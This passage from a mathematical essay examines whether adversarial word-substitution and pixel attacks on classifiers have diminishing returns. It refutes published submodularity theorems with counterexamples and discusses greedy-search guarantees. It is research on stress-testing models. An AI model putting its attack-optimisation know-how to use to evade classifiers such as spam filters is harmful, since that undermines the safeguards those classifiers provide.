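| True-class cross-entropy, −log(1 − p) | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.81 | Supermodular |
| Target probability, p | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.15 | Neither |

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the class in question. The gains in target log-probability and true-class cross-entropy always add up to 1 here, because the two objectives add up to the log-odds. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) points out the same relation for image attacks, where the margin loss, which compares the classes' raw scores (logits), is equivalent to the sum of the targeted and untargeted cross-entropy losses. The paper proposes using the difference between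 the probabilities instead. With two classes this difference is 2p − 1, so its gains are twice those in the bottom row.

Probability as a function of log-odds is convex below p = 0.5 and concave above it. An attack starts where the classifier is confident in the true class, so returns on the probability scale increase until the attack reaches the decision boundary. Lei and colleagues maximise the target's probability and stop their searches at 0.7. An attack that starts at 0.01 has covered 84% of the distance to 0.7, measured in log-odds, before returns begin to diminish. Their theorems for specific text classifiers avoid this problem by leaving out the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities.

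*Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) uses a loss by Carlini and Wagner on the log-odds scale. The loss is the log-probability of the true class minus that of its strongest rival, with negative values set to zero. With two classes, minimising it means maximising the smaller of z and 0, which is concave in z. The four changes then gain 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the objective is submodular and changes past the boundary add nothing.

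### Why Moon and colleagues' two-pixel example fails

The table also accounts for Moon and colleagues' two-pixel counterexample. Both weights are −1, so raising a pixel from −1 to +1 adds 2 to the log-odds of the wrong class, which go from −2 to 0 and then to 2. The objective is the cross-entropy of the true class, so each gain is the sum of two consecutive entries in the cross-entropy row. Raising the first pixel adds 0.19 + 0.38 = 0.57, and raising the second adds 0.62 + 0.81 = 1.43. The pixels do not interact inside this classifier, so the larger second gain comes entirely from the convexity of the loss.

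In a targeted attack on the same classifier, the objective is the target's log-probability and the gains are 1.43 and 0.57, so this objective is submodular. The example therefore refutes submodularity only for untargeted attacks.

On larger images, where weights have mixed signs, neither the untargeted nor the targeted loss has diminishing returns on every pair of values. Suppose a linear classifier gives positive weights to half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and negative weights to the rest. In about half of the 4.7 million pairs, the two weights then have the same sign. The untargeted loss has increasing returns on these pairs, and the targeted loss has increasing returns on the others.

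### The same attack with a different guarantee

At each step, greedy picks the addition that gives the objective its highest value. Applying an increasing function to the objective does not change which addition that is, so greedy makes the same choices under all four losses, ties aside, as does a local search that always takes the best step. For a linear classifier, greedy takes the largest contributions first and finds the best attack for every budget. This remains true on the cross-entropy scale, where the 63% guarantee does not apply, so the lack of a guarantee is not evidence that greedy attacks are weak.

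Some other methods depend on the size of the gains. Double greedy uses them to set its probabilities, and lazy greedy uses gains from earlier steps as upper bounds on current gains. In the example, the earlier gains are upper bounds when measured in log-probability but lower bounds when measured in cross-entropy.

Gradient attacks can also depend on the scale of the loss. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defence whose developers reported that a repeated gradient attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the margin loss. The paper calls such a large gap atypical and suggests that the attack was implemented in a non-standard way. It also says that the gradient of cross-entropy can vary by several orders of magnitude, while the gradient of the margin loss usually varies by no more than one. In the two-class formula, the slope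 of cross-entropy is 0.5 at the boundary but only 0.00005 at log-odds of −10.

A concave scale makes submodularity easier to obtain but weakens the resulting guarantee. Bilmes and Bai prove that an increasing concave function of a monotone submodular function is also monotone and submodular, a result also found in *Learning with Submodular Functions*. So if the log-odds have diminishing returns, the target's log-probability does too, but the reverse does not hold.

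Suppose the best attack with four changes raises the target's log-odds from −2 to 2. Greedy is guaranteed at least 68.4% of the best attack's gain in whichever quantity is submodular. If the log-odds are submodular, greedy reaches a target probability of at least 0.68, which is a successful attack. If the attacker knows only that the log-probability is submodular, the guaranteed probability drops to 0.47, which is too low to guarantee success.

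Economists have studied what rescaling can achieve because consumers' preferences fix only the order of utilities, not their size. In *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable*, Chambers and Echenique (2006) prove that any strictly increasing function on a finite lattice, such as the subsets of a finite ground set, has an increasing rescaling that is supermodular. They note that the proof also works for decreasing functions, so reversing the signs shows that any strictly increasing attack objective has an increasing rescaling that is submodular.

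A set function can be given diminishing returns by replacing its distinct values, from lowest to highest, with 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, so that each step is half the one before. A larger set starts from a higher value, and all the steps above that value add up to less than the next step available to the smaller set, so returns diminish. But the highest value is now just under 2, and the greedy algorithm is guaranteed only about 63% of that, or 1.26, which rules out just the two lowest values. For the guarantee to be useful, the objective has to be submodular on a scale where 63% of the maximum gain is still a strong attack.

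If two changes gain nothing separately but succeed together, no rescaling of the loss makes returns diminish, because the first gain stays at zero and the second stays positive. *A Note on Ordinal Submodularity* (Fujishige and Mizutani, 2026) compares several weaker forms of submodularity that depend only on the order of the values. One requires that if adding some items to a set does not raise its value, adding them to a larger set does not either. Two changes that work only together violate even this condition. The paper's theorems concern minimisation, and a condition on order alone could not guarantee an attacker any particular share of the best gain.

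### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the losses are no longer functions of a single number, and they can rank attacks differently. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) compares two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image. In the first, the true class has a probability of 30.25% and a loss of 1.196, but it is still the classifier's top choice, so the attack fails. In the second, the true class has a higher probability (34.74%) and a lower loss (1.057), but another class is now more probable, so the attack succeeds. An attacker who maximises the loss on the true class would prefer the failed attack.

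Extra classes can also create increasing returns on the log-probability scale, even when changes have purely additive effects on the logits and each one helps the attacker. Suppose the target has a logit of 0 and two rival classes have logits of 3. One change lowers the first rival's logit to 0, and another lowers the second's to 0. Either change alone raises the target's log-probability by only 0.62, because the other rival's logit is still 3. Adding the remaining change raises it by another 2.00. The margin, which is the target's logit minus its strongest rival's, rises by 0 with the first change made and by 3 with the second, so no rescaling of the margin can make it submodular.

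In the three-class example, the target's log-probability is a concave function of the logits, yet returns do not diminish, so concavity is not enough when a function has several inputs. Bilmes and Bai show this with a concave function of two inputs that equals 1 when both are 0 or both are 1, and 0 when only one of them is 1. They prove that an increasing concave function of several monotone submodular functions is submodular if its slope in each input never rises when any input rises. The three-class example violates this condition because slightly lowering the second rival's logit raises the target's log-probability by 0.49 per unit at the start and by 0.91 per unit after the first rival's logit has fallen.

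### Replacing the objective with a straight line

An attacker can also remove the curve by approximating the objective. A first-order Taylor approximation replaces a function with the straight line, or in several dimensions the plane, that has the same value and slope at a chosen point. Let v be the embeddings of the original text, u those of the edited text and C the target's score. Then

C(u) ≈ C(v) + ∇C(v) · (u − v),

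where ∇C(v) is the gradient. The embeddings of the words form one long vector, so the last term is a sum with a separate part for each word. This separation makes the approximated objective modular in Lei and colleagues' proof, and a single gradient is enough to rank the words.

The weights in their proof need a correction because they give each word the value of its best option without subtracting the value of the original word. The function remains modular, but ranking words by these weights would put a word whose value stays at 5 above one whose value rises from 0 to 1 with a substitute.

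For images, the approximation turns Moon and colleagues' objective into a constant plus 2ε times the sum of the gradient's entries for the pixels in S. The best S contains exactly the pixels with positive entries. Choosing this S gives the fast gradient sign method, a standard white-box attack that moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient. Projected gradient descent repeats the calculation with a new gradient at each step.

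If the classifier is smooth, the approximation's error grows with the square of the distance between the original and edited embeddings. In the four-change example, the probability's initial slope predicts a total gain of 0.42, but the actual gain is 0.76. The approximation still ranks the changes correctly in this example because the classifier is linear before the final curve.

In a neural network, the ranking can fail too. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit's input is −1 and a substitute raises it by 3. The output rises from 0 to 2, but the slope at −1 is zero, so the approximation predicts no gain and ranks the substitute last. Lei and colleagues blame this kink at zero and the distance between synonyms for the poor performance of attacks based on the approximation.

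### Diminishing returns through several layers

Because an increasing concave function of a monotone submodular function is also submodular, Bilmes and Bai can apply the rule layer by layer to define deep submodular functions. Each unit in the first layer sums non-negative contributions from the chosen items and applies an increasing concave function to the total. Units in later layers do the same with the outputs of earlier units, again with non-negative weights.

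The extra layers can represent overlap between features. In Bilmes and Bai's example, the items are pictures containing squares, triangles and circles, and the value of a set is the sum of the square roots of the three counts. A set with nine of each shape scores 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. To make squares and triangles partly redundant, they add the square roots of those two counts and take the square root of the sum. The same set now scores √6 + 3 ≈ 5.4, and a set with more circles can score higher. They also prove that each additional layer allows new functions, although no number of layers can represent every submodular function.

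A neural network with non-negative weights fits this pattern if its inputs are zeros and ones and its activation functions are increasing and concave for non-negative inputs. The sigmoid, which has the same formula as the probability curve above, qualifies because it is concave from 0 upwards. ReLU also qualifies, but only trivially, because it returns non-negative inputs unchanged, which makes the whole network linear.

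A negative bias, a constant that lowers a unit's input, can break the pattern of diminishing returns. The target probability in the four-change example is the output of a sigmoid unit with a bias of −2 and four weights of 1, and it is not submodular. A ReLU unit with a bias of −1 and two weights of 1 outputs 0 when only one input is on and 1 when both are, so it responds only to changes made together.

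Ordinary training allows negative weights and biases, so a typical trained network may not belong to this class. Lei and colleagues note that deep submodular functions do not necessarily cover their attack objective, which also involves choosing among substitutes for each word.

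## Text classifiers for which submodularity has been proved

Lei and colleagues state two theorems that the attack objective has diminishing returns, one for certain convolutional text classifiers, which read a text in short windows, and one for certain recurrent ones, which read it word by word. The recurrent theorem is correct, but the convolutional theorem is false as stated, although a narrower version holds. Neither theorem covers the networks they attack in their experiments.

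### The convolutional theorem

A word-level convolutional network turns each word into an embedding and divides the text into windows of h words. It then applies a number of filters to every window. A filter is a list of weights, and its response to window i is

c<sub>ij</sub> = φ(w<sub>j</sub> · v<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>j</sub>),

where v<sub>i</sub> contains the embeddings of the words in the window, w<sub>j</sub> and b<sub>j</sub> are the weights and bias of filter j, and φ is the activation function. Max-pooling then keeps only the highest response of each filter, ĉ<sub>j</sub> = max<sub>i</sub> c<sub>ij</sub>. The target class's score is a weighted sum of these maxima, C = Σ<sub>j</sub> w′<sub>j</sub>ĉ<sub>j</sub> + b′.

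The theorem has these conditions:

- The network has no softmax layer and no dropout, a technique that switches off random units.
- The windows do not overlap.
- The output weights w′<sub>j</sub> are all non-negative.
- The activation function never decreases. Lei and colleagues name ReLU, sigmoid and tanh as examples.
- Every permitted substitute gives every filter at least as large an input as the original word does.

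Under these conditions, f(S), the best score the attacker can reach by editing only words in S, is submodular. The theorem holds for any window length and any number of substitutes per word.

### Why max-pooling gives diminishing returns

The claim is true when each window holds one word and each word has one substitute. Let m<sub>j</sub> be filter j's highest response to the original text, and let r<sub>ij</sub> be its response to the substitute for word i. No substitute lowers any response, so after the attacker edits the words in S,

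ĉ<sub>j</sub>(S) = max(m<sub>j</sub>, max<sub>i∈S</sub> r<sub>ij</sub>).

Adding word u raises this maximum by r<sub>uj</sub> − ĉ<sub>j</sub>(S) if that is positive, and by zero otherwise. Enlarging S never lowers ĉ<sub>j</sub>(S), so the gain from u cannot grow. A sum of these maxima over the filters, with non-negative weights, also has diminishing returns.

Functions of this kind are called facility-location functions, after the problem of choosing warehouse sites when each customer uses the best available site. Here the filters correspond to the customers. *CAR* (2026), which uses such a function to decide which parts of an image a model should keep, gives the same short proof.

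Suppose two filters have output weights 1 and 2, and each has a highest response of 1 to the original text. Replacing word 1 raises the first filter's highest response to 3, and replacing word 2 raises both filters' highest responses to 2. On its own, replacing word 2 adds 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 to the score. After word 1 has been replaced, it adds only 2, because the first filter's highest response is already 3.

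The condition on output weights is necessary even in this simple case. Suppose the substitute for word 1 activates filters A and N, and the substitute for word 2 activates B and N. If A and B have weight 1 and N has weight −1, either change alone scores 0, but both together score 1 because N's weight counts only once.

The condition on substitutes is necessary too. Suppose word 1 activates filter A, its substitute activates filter B instead, and the substitute for word 2 activates A. The score is 1 before any change and after either change alone, but 2 after both. The condition is also very restrictive. If a substitute were equally likely to raise or lower each filter's input, independently across filters, only one substitute in 1,024 would qualify in a network with ten filters.

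### Two changes in the same window

Lei and colleagues prove their theorem for one-word windows and call the case of longer windows "essentially the same". But a longer window lets two changes combine inside the activation function, before max-pooling.

A network whose only filter is the ReLU unit with weights (1, 1) and bias −1, and whose output weight is 1, gives a counterexample. The text has a single two-word window, and each word has embedding 0 and a substitute with embedding 1. The network meets every condition of the theorem, but the first substitution leaves the output unchanged and the second raises it by 1.

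The same thing happens with the other activation functions that Lei and colleagues name, if the bias is −2:

| Activation | Bias | No change | One change | Both changes | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | −2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Tanh | −2 | −0.96 | −0.76 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

The theorem is false even without the bias. When several words contribute to the same window, max-pooling over a modular function does not always give a submodular one, as Lei and colleagues claim in their proof sketch that it does. Suppose the ReLU filter has no bias and the text has two windows. In the first window, the contributions of words 1 and 2 can each rise from 0 to 1. In the second, the contribution of word 3 can rise from 0 to 1.5. Once word 3 has changed, the highest response is 1.5, and changing word 1 adds nothing because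 its window reaches only 1. If word 2 has changed as well, changing word 1 raises the first window's response to 2 and the highest response by 0.5.

The approximation guarantee fails along with submodularity. Suppose the ReLU filter with bias −1 has an output weight of 100, and a second window has two words that, when changed, each raise a separate filter from 0 to 1, with output weight 1. An attacker who may change two words can score 100 by changing both words in the first window. Either change alone adds nothing, so greedy search changes the two words in the second window instead and ends with a score of 2. Increasing the first filter's output weight can make greedy's share of the best score arbitrarily small, so no constant factor holds for all networks that meet the theorem's conditions.

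The argument can be kept for longer windows in two ways. The attacker can be limited to editing at most one word per window, so that no filter covers two changes. Alternatively, each item in the ground set can be a whole rewritten window. The appendix's suggestion to replace a single word's embedding with that of its window is valid for this ground set, but the attacker's limit must then count edited windows instead of edited words. The ground set also becomes large, since a three-word window with 15 substitutes per word has 16³ − 1 = 4,095 possible rewrites.

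### Several substitutes for one word

One-word windows remove this problem, but the theorem can still fail when a word has more than one substitute. The best substitute may then depend on which other words the attacker can edit, as in the example with features p, q and r near the start.

Consider a network with one-word windows and five filters, all with output weight 1. No original word activates any filter. The permitted substitutes activate these filters:

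| Word | Substitute | Filters activated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1, 2, 5 |
| 1 | b | 3, 4 |
| 2 | c | 1, 5 |
| 3 | d | 2 |

An attacker who can edit only word 1 chooses a and scores 3. Being able to edit word 3 as well gives a gain of 0, because a with d and b with d each cover three filters.

If the attacker can edit words 1 and 2, the best choice is b with c, which covers filters 1, 3, 4 and 5 and scores 4. Adding word 3 also covers filter 2 and raises the score to 5. The gain from word 3 has grown from 0 to 1, although the network meets every condition of the theorem.

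The mistake is in the last part of the proof, where Lei and colleagues move from fixed substitutions to the best substitutions for a set of words. They correctly show that if the substitutions stay fixed, adding one more gains less in a larger set. They then equate the increase in the best score with the largest increase over all ways of editing the set. These can differ, because the edit whose score rises most when a word is added may not be the edit with the highest score.

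In the example, substitute b benefits most from d, which raises b's score from 2 to 3. The proof therefore uses a gain of 1 for word 3 when the attacker can also edit word 1. But a already scores 3 without d, so the true gain is 0. For the larger set, the true gain is 1, which matches the proof. The true gain therefore rises from 0 to 1 as the set grows, which violates submodularity, but the violation does not appear in the proof because it uses a gain of 1 for both sets.

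The theorem would hold for one-word windows if each word had a single substitute that was best for every filter. The attacker could then choose that substitute regardless of the other edits.

### A repair for one-word windows

Without such a substitute, the attacker can change the ground set. Instead of word positions, the items become pairs (i, t), each meaning "replace word i with its substitute t". For a set P of pairs, define

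F(P) = b′ + Σ<sub>j</sub> w′<sub>j</sub> max(m<sub>j</sub>, max<sub>(i,t)∈P</sub> r<sub>ij</sub><sup>(t)</sup>),

where r<sub>ij</sub><sup>(t)</sup> is filter j's response to substitute t of word i. This is again a facility-location function plus a constant, so it is monotone and submodular. The formula also gives a value to sets with two substitutes for the same word, which correspond to no actual text. A partition matroid constraint excludes them, and for every permitted set F equals the network's score.

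After this change, the objective also takes only one query to evaluate, fewer than f(S), because each permitted set of pairs specifies exactly one text.

The repair weakens the guarantee, since plain greedy search is guaranteed to achieve only 1/2 of the best gain under this constraint. In the five-filter network, greedy search first picks a, which activates three filters. Neither c nor d then adds anything, so it finishes with a score of 3. The best attack uses b, c and d and scores 5. Greedy search therefore reaches 60% of the best score, less than the 63% that Lei and colleagues claim for it.

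A network with one-word windows also gives a text the same score whatever the order of its words, because max-pooling discards their positions. It cannot learn, for example, that "not" reverses the meaning of the word that follows it.

### The recurrent theorem

A recurrent network reads the text from left to right and carries a hidden state from word to word. In the network that Lei and colleagues study, the hidden state is a single number, which each word updates:

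h<sub>t</sub> = φ(w h<sub>t−1</sub> + z<sub>t</sub>).

Here z<sub>t</sub> is the contribution of word t, a weighted sum of the entries in its embedding plus a bias. After T words, the target's score is y h<sub>T</sub>. The theorem is that the attack objective is submodular if w and y are positive and φ is concave and non-decreasing. It holds for texts of any length and any weights on the embedding entries.

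Lei and colleagues call the result quite surprising, because the effect of an early word passes through every later step and the words do not act separately. A derivative shows why returns still diminish. Let a<sub>t</sub> = w h<sub>t−1</sub> + z<sub>t</sub> be the input to the activation function at step t. By the chain rule, the score changes with word t's contribution at the rate

∂C/∂z<sub>t</sub> = y φ′(a<sub>t</sub>) × [w φ′(a<sub>t+1</sub>)] × … × [w φ′(a<sub>T</sub>)].

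If the attacker also raises the contribution of another word s, the inputs before step s stay the same and the input at step s rises. No later input can fall, because w is positive and φ never decreases. Since φ is concave, its slope φ′ cannot grow when its input rises. Every factor in the product is non-negative and none grows, so the product cannot grow either.

The gain from changing word t is the integral of this rate as z<sub>t</sub> moves from its old value to its new one. Making other helpful changes first does not raise the rate at any point, so it does not raise the gain. If φ has kinks, the same argument works with one-sided slopes.

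For example, let φ(x) = 1 − e<sup>−x</sup>, w = y = 1, and take two words whose contributions can each rise from 0 to 1, with an initial hidden state of 0. Changing word 2 alone raises the score from 0 to 0.63. Changing word 1 alone raises it to 0.47, since its effect passes through the activation function twice. Changing both raises it to 0.80, so changing word 2 adds only 0.34 after word 1 has changed, and changing word 1 adds only 0.17 after word 2 has changed.

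Lei and colleagues prove the result without derivatives. Their lemma shows that a fixed increase in the hidden state has less effect on the final score when the attacker has also changed a later word. They apply the lemma once for each additional change, then use concavity again for changes to earlier words.

At the end of their proof, they again confuse the increase in a maximum with the largest increase, but here the theorem still holds. Each word affects the score only through the number z<sub>t</sub>, and the score never falls when z<sub>t</sub> rises, so the substitute with the largest z<sub>t</sub> is best whatever else the attacker changes. If no substitute has a larger z<sub>t</sub> than the original word, the attacker leaves the word alone. Each word therefore effectively has one substitute, and the derivative argument applies directly.

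### Signs, activations and width

Both sign conditions matter. If y is negative, the attacker has to lower the hidden state, and lowering a concave function has increasing returns. For example, a two-class classifier might score "spam" as h<sub>T</sub> and "not spam" as −h<sub>T</sub>. The theorem then covers attacks that make an ordinary email look like spam, but not the attacks a spammer would want, which get spam through the filter.

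When w is negative, returns can increase even if y is positive. Let w = −1, y = 1 and φ(x) = min(x, 0), with an initial hidden state of 0 and a three-word text whose contributions are −1, 0 and −1. The attacker can raise the first contribution to 0, lower the second to −1, or do both. The final score is −1 with no change or only one, and 0 with both.

The condition on the activation function is the hardest to meet. A non-constant concave function that never decreases must fall without limit as its input gets smaller, because wherever it rises, its slope is at least as large at every smaller input. This rules out every non-constant activation function with a lower bound. ReLU never goes below 0, sigmoid stays above 0 and tanh stays above −1, so none of them is concave everywhere.

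With ReLU and w = y = 1, two words are enough for a counterexample to submodularity. Suppose changing the first word raises its contribution from 0 to 1, and changing the second raises its contribution from −1 to 0. The network then outputs 1 if both words change and 0 otherwise.

If every step's input is non-negative on the original text and w is positive, helpful changes keep those inputs non-negative. All three functions are concave for non-negative inputs, so the theorem's argument applies.

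The derivative argument extends to networks with more hidden units if all the weights between units and all the output weights are non-negative, and no substitute lowers any unit's input. Such a network has the same form as Bilmes and Bai's deep submodular functions. But a word now contributes a list of numbers, so the best substitute for one unit may not be the best for another. When words have several substitutes, the ground set must therefore again consist of pairs of words and substitutes. The extension also again requires each substitute to affect every unit in the same direction, a restriction that a network with one unit avoids.

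### The networks in the experiments

The two models that Lei and colleagues attack resemble the ones in their theoretical analysis only in the general type of network, although Lei and colleagues say the models "echo" that analysis.

| Property | Network in the theorems | Network in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional windows | No overlap; the proof works only for one-word windows | Three words |
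| Dropout in the convolutional network | None | 5% |
| Score | Raw score of the target class | Probability of the target class |
| Substitutes in the convolutional network | Raise every filter's input | Similar in meaning and grammar to the original |
| Recurrent network | One hidden unit | Long short-term memory (LSTM) network with 512 units |

The paper does not give the convolutional network's stride, which is the number of words between the starts of neighbouring windows. With the usual stride of 1, most words belong to three windows, and two neighbouring edits share at least two of them. The paper also does not mention constraining the sign of the output weights during training.

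Lei and colleagues choose substitutes without regard to the filters. They take each word's neighbours from embeddings made for paraphrasing, then discard those that change the meaning too much or are too unlikely under a language model. Their full attack also paraphrases whole sentences before it changes single words. They note that a paraphrase usually changes the number of words. Every later word can then move to a different place in its window.

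Using the target class's raw score avoids the softmax's curvature, but that score alone does not determine the classification. In a two-class network, the classification depends on the difference between the two classes' scores, which need not be submodular even when both scores are. The repaired convolutional result applies to this difference only if no filter adds more to the rival's score than to the target's.

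Dropout normally runs only during training, but Lei and colleagues' conference slides label the convolutional network in the attack results as having 5% dropout. Their anonymous submission, *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, suggests that dropout partly explains why their method, which replaces several words at a time, did so well against this network. A single replacement could change the score too little to stand out from the random variation from dropout. The final paper omits this remark.

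That variation can be large. If 100 filters each contribute 0.1 to the score and dropout removes each contribution with probability 5%, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.22, about twice the contribution of any single filter. On average, dropout only scales every filter's contribution by the same factor, so the average score would still be submodular if the network met the repaired theorem's conditions. But an attacker who measures each gain only once may see gains grow or shrink at random.

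The LSTM differs more from the network its theorem covers. It has 512 units, and it also contains gates, which multiply a stored value by a number between 0 and 1 to control how much of it the network keeps. Multiplication can easily produce increasing returns. Suppose an earlier word determines the value in a memory cell, a later word determines the gate, and the attacker can raise each from 0.1 to 0.9. The amount kept is 0.01 at first, 0.09 after either change and 0.81 after both, so the first change adds 0.08 and the second adds 0.72. The recurrent networks covered by the theorem only add the old state to the new word's contribution, so they have no such products.

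Greedy attacks still work on both networks, but this does not show that the objective is submodular, because they also work on a linear classifier with a cross-entropy loss.

### Published versions and work on attention

The conference paper, the anonymous submission and the official proceedings page all present the result as a proof of submodularity. The conference paper's abstract adds that this holds under a simplifying assumption, but the abstract on the proceedings page leaves this out and refers to "some popular neural network text classifiers".

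The slides shorten the theorems further by omitting the conditions that substitutes raise every filter's input and that w and y are positive. The counterexamples above show that these shorter statements are false even when each word has only one substitute.

A search that included the proceedings page found no published correction or extension of either theorem. Two years later, Liu and colleagues stated that the objective of a text attack can be non-submodular. Their example is a sentiment classifier, with the probability of the "negative" label as the objective. This does not directly contradict the theorems, which concern raw scores rather than probabilities.

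The search also found no proof that an attack objective is submodular for a classifier based on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word draws on the others in a transformer model. Several papers combine attention with submodularity for other purposes. *Resurrecting Submodularity for Neural Text Generation* (2019) changes the attention mechanism by applying a concave function to the total attention that each input position has received, so that further attention to the same position counts for less. The ordinary total is modular, so the diminishing returns come only from the added function.

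*Supportive Token Revealing for Fast Diffusion Language Model Decoding* (2026) addresses which words a text generator should settle first. It scores a set of words with a facility-location function built from attention weights, and proves that this score is monotone and submodular. *H2O* (2023), which aims to make text generation more efficient, offers only the intuition that a new word adds less information when the words already chosen cover the same concepts. Both arguments concern a score for selecting words, so they do not establish how a classifier's output changes when an attacker replaces those words.

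Attention can produce increasing returns for the same reason a gate can. Suppose the output is the value carried by word 2 multiplied by the share of attention it receives from word 1. Replacing word 1 raises that share from 0.05 to 0.95, and replacing word 2 raises the value from 0 to 1. Replacing word 2 then adds 0.05 to the output on its own, but 0.95 if word 1 has already been replaced. A proof for attention models would need either conditions that exclude such pairs of substitutions or a guarantee that holds despite some of them.

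## Guarantees when submodularity holds only approximately

Liu and colleagues tested the attack objective on 300 texts, 100 from each of three standard datasets, and found it submodular for only one text. Their test counts any violation, however small. In one of their examples, a classifier gives a text a probability of 24 millionths of being negative. One substitution adds 2.3 millionths and another adds 2.9, but the two together add 7.1, more than the 5.2 that submodularity allows.

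The size of this violation depends on how it is measured. The difference, 1.9 millionths, is negligible next to the change in probability that an attacker needs. The ratio of 5.2 to 7.1 is 0.74, well below 1. Guarantees for greedy search use the ratio, and those for local search use the difference.

### The submodularity ratio

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, introduced the ratio to explain why greedy search works well in linear regression, where the task is to choose a few variables that best predict another. Suppose that greedy has already chosen the items in L, and let S be a set of up to k further items. The separate gains of the items in S, as a share of their joint gain, are

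[Σ<sub>x∈S</sub> f(x | L)] / [f(L ∪ S) − f(L)].

The submodularity ratio γ is the smallest value of this fraction over all such L and S. The fraction is always 1 when S has one item, so γ is at most 1. It equals 1 when f is submodular, and it is 0 when some items don't increase f individually but do increase it together.

The greedy proof changes in only one step, where the joint gain of the best set's items is now at most 1/γ times the sum of their separate gains. Each greedy step therefore closes at least γ/k of the remaining gap instead of 1/k. After k steps, greedy achieves at least 1 − e<sup>−γ</sup> of the best gain, which is 63% for γ = 1, 39% for γ = 0.5 and 10% for γ = 0.1.

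Taking more greedy steps can compensate for a low γ. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2016) shows that after r steps greedy has at least 1 − e<sup>−γr/k</sup> of the best gain from k items. With γ = 0.5, an attacker who makes 2k changes instead of k recovers the 63% guarantee. But γ must then cover the larger sets that greedy builds, and it may be lower for them. *Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity* (2017) uses the same ratio to extend the guarantees for stochastic greedy and distributed greedy to functions that are not submodular.

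The ratio depends on the scale of the loss. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, the target's log-odds start at −2 and each of four changes adds 1. The four losses then give these values:

| Objective | γ | Greedy's guaranteed share of the best gain | Greedy's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1 | 63% | 100% |
| Target log-probability | 1 | 63% | 100% |
| Target probability | 0.73 | 52% | 100% |
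| True-class cross-entropy | 0.37 | 31% | 100% |

The low values of γ here reflect only the curve of the loss.

Computing γ exactly requires the value of every set of up to k items, because the definition includes the case where L is empty. Those values are already enough to identify the best attack. Sampling pairs of sets can only give an upper bound on γ. A single pair with a ratio of 0.2 proves that γ is at most 0.2, but high ratios in any number of sampled pairs don't prove that γ is high. A useful guarantee therefore has to come from a known property of the function.

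### How curvature limits the ratio

For regression, Das and Kempe prove that γ is always at least the smallest eigenvalue of the predictors' correlation matrix. Suppose two predictors have a correlation of 0.9, and the target has a correlation of 0.2 with the first and −0.2 with the second. Each predictor alone explains 4% of the target's variance, but together they explain 80%, so the ratio is 0.08/0.80 = 0.1, which equals the smallest eigenvalue.

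The bound can be far too pessimistic. With the same matrix, if the target has a correlation of 0.2 with each predictor, the two together explain only 4.2% of its variance and the ratio is 1.9. In Das and Kempe's experiments on two real datasets and a synthetic one, the matrices' smallest eigenvalues were near zero, but γ was much larger.

Elenberg and colleagues extend the bound from regression to any smooth function l with suitable curvature. Their set function f(S) is the highest value of l when only the coefficients in S may differ from zero, minus its value when all are zero. They require l to lie below its tangent plane by between m/2 and M/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. The lower limit is strong concavity and the upper limit is smoothness. Both need to hold only for vectors with few non-zero entries.

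The proof compares two estimates, both based on the gradient ∇ at the current solution:

1. Adding all the coefficients in S at once gains at most ‖∇<sub>S</sub>‖²/(2m), because l falls away from its tangent plane at least as fast as m requires.
2. Adding coefficient j alone gains at least ∇<sub>j</sub>²/(2M), because a step of length ∇<sub>j</sub>/M achieves that much. Summing over S gives ‖∇<sub>S</sub>‖²/(2M).

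Dividing the second estimate by the first gives γ ≥ m/M. With m = 1 and M = 4, the greedy algorithm achieves at least 22% of the best possible gain. Elenberg and colleagues point out that m/M never exceeds 1, so this method cannot prove that a function is submodular.

The same factor, 1 − e<sup>−m/M</sup>, applies to orthogonal matching pursuit, which ranks the candidates by the gradient instead of trying each one. After each choice, it refits all the chosen coefficients and recomputes the gradient.

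### A curvature condition for attacks on discrete data

*Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (KDD 2020) applies this approach to attacks. The input is a list of features, such as the steps of a cyberattack, and each feature takes one or more values from a fixed list. Each binary entry b<sub>i</sub> records whether a particular value is present, and the attacker switches entries on or off. As in the text attack of Lei and colleagues, the objective g(S) is the highest target-class score the attacker can reach by making any of the changes in S.

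The condition on the classifier's score f resembles that of Elenberg and colleagues, but m may be negative:

−(M/2)‖y − x‖² ≤ f(y) − f(x) − ∇f(x) · (y − x) ≤ −(m/2)‖y − x‖².

A negative m lets the score curve upwards, as it does in most neural networks. The main theorem states that γ ≥ m/M if m is positive. Otherwise,

γ ≥ 1/(2Mψ), where ψ = 1 + k²|m|/(2‖∇f(b)‖²)

and the gradient is taken at the original input, over the entries that change. Greedy would then have a guarantee above zero against almost any smooth classifier, including those whose scores have increasing returns.

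The theorem is false for binary changes. Take two possible changes and the score

f = 1.5b<sub>1</sub> + 1.5b<sub>2</sub> − 2b<sub>1</sub>² − 2b<sub>2</sub>² + 3b<sub>1</sub>b<sub>2</sub>.

This function is strongly concave with m = 1 and M = 7, so the theorem gives γ ≥ 1/7. But the score starts at 0, falls to −0.5 after either change alone and rises to 2 after both. Since neither change is worth making alone, each adds 0 to g, but together they add 2, so γ = 0. If the attacker can make at most two changes and a third option adds 0.01, greedy picks that option first and ends with 0.01 instead of 2.

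The proof by Elenberg and colleagues depends on taking steps of the right length. Setting b<sub>1</sub> to 0.375 would raise the score by 0.28, but an attacker on discrete data can only make the whole change, which overshoots. The second formula also fails. For f = −b<sub>1</sub> − b<sub>2</sub> + 3b<sub>1</sub>b<sub>2</sub>, M is 3 and m is −3, so the formula gives γ ≥ 1/24, but the true value is again 0.

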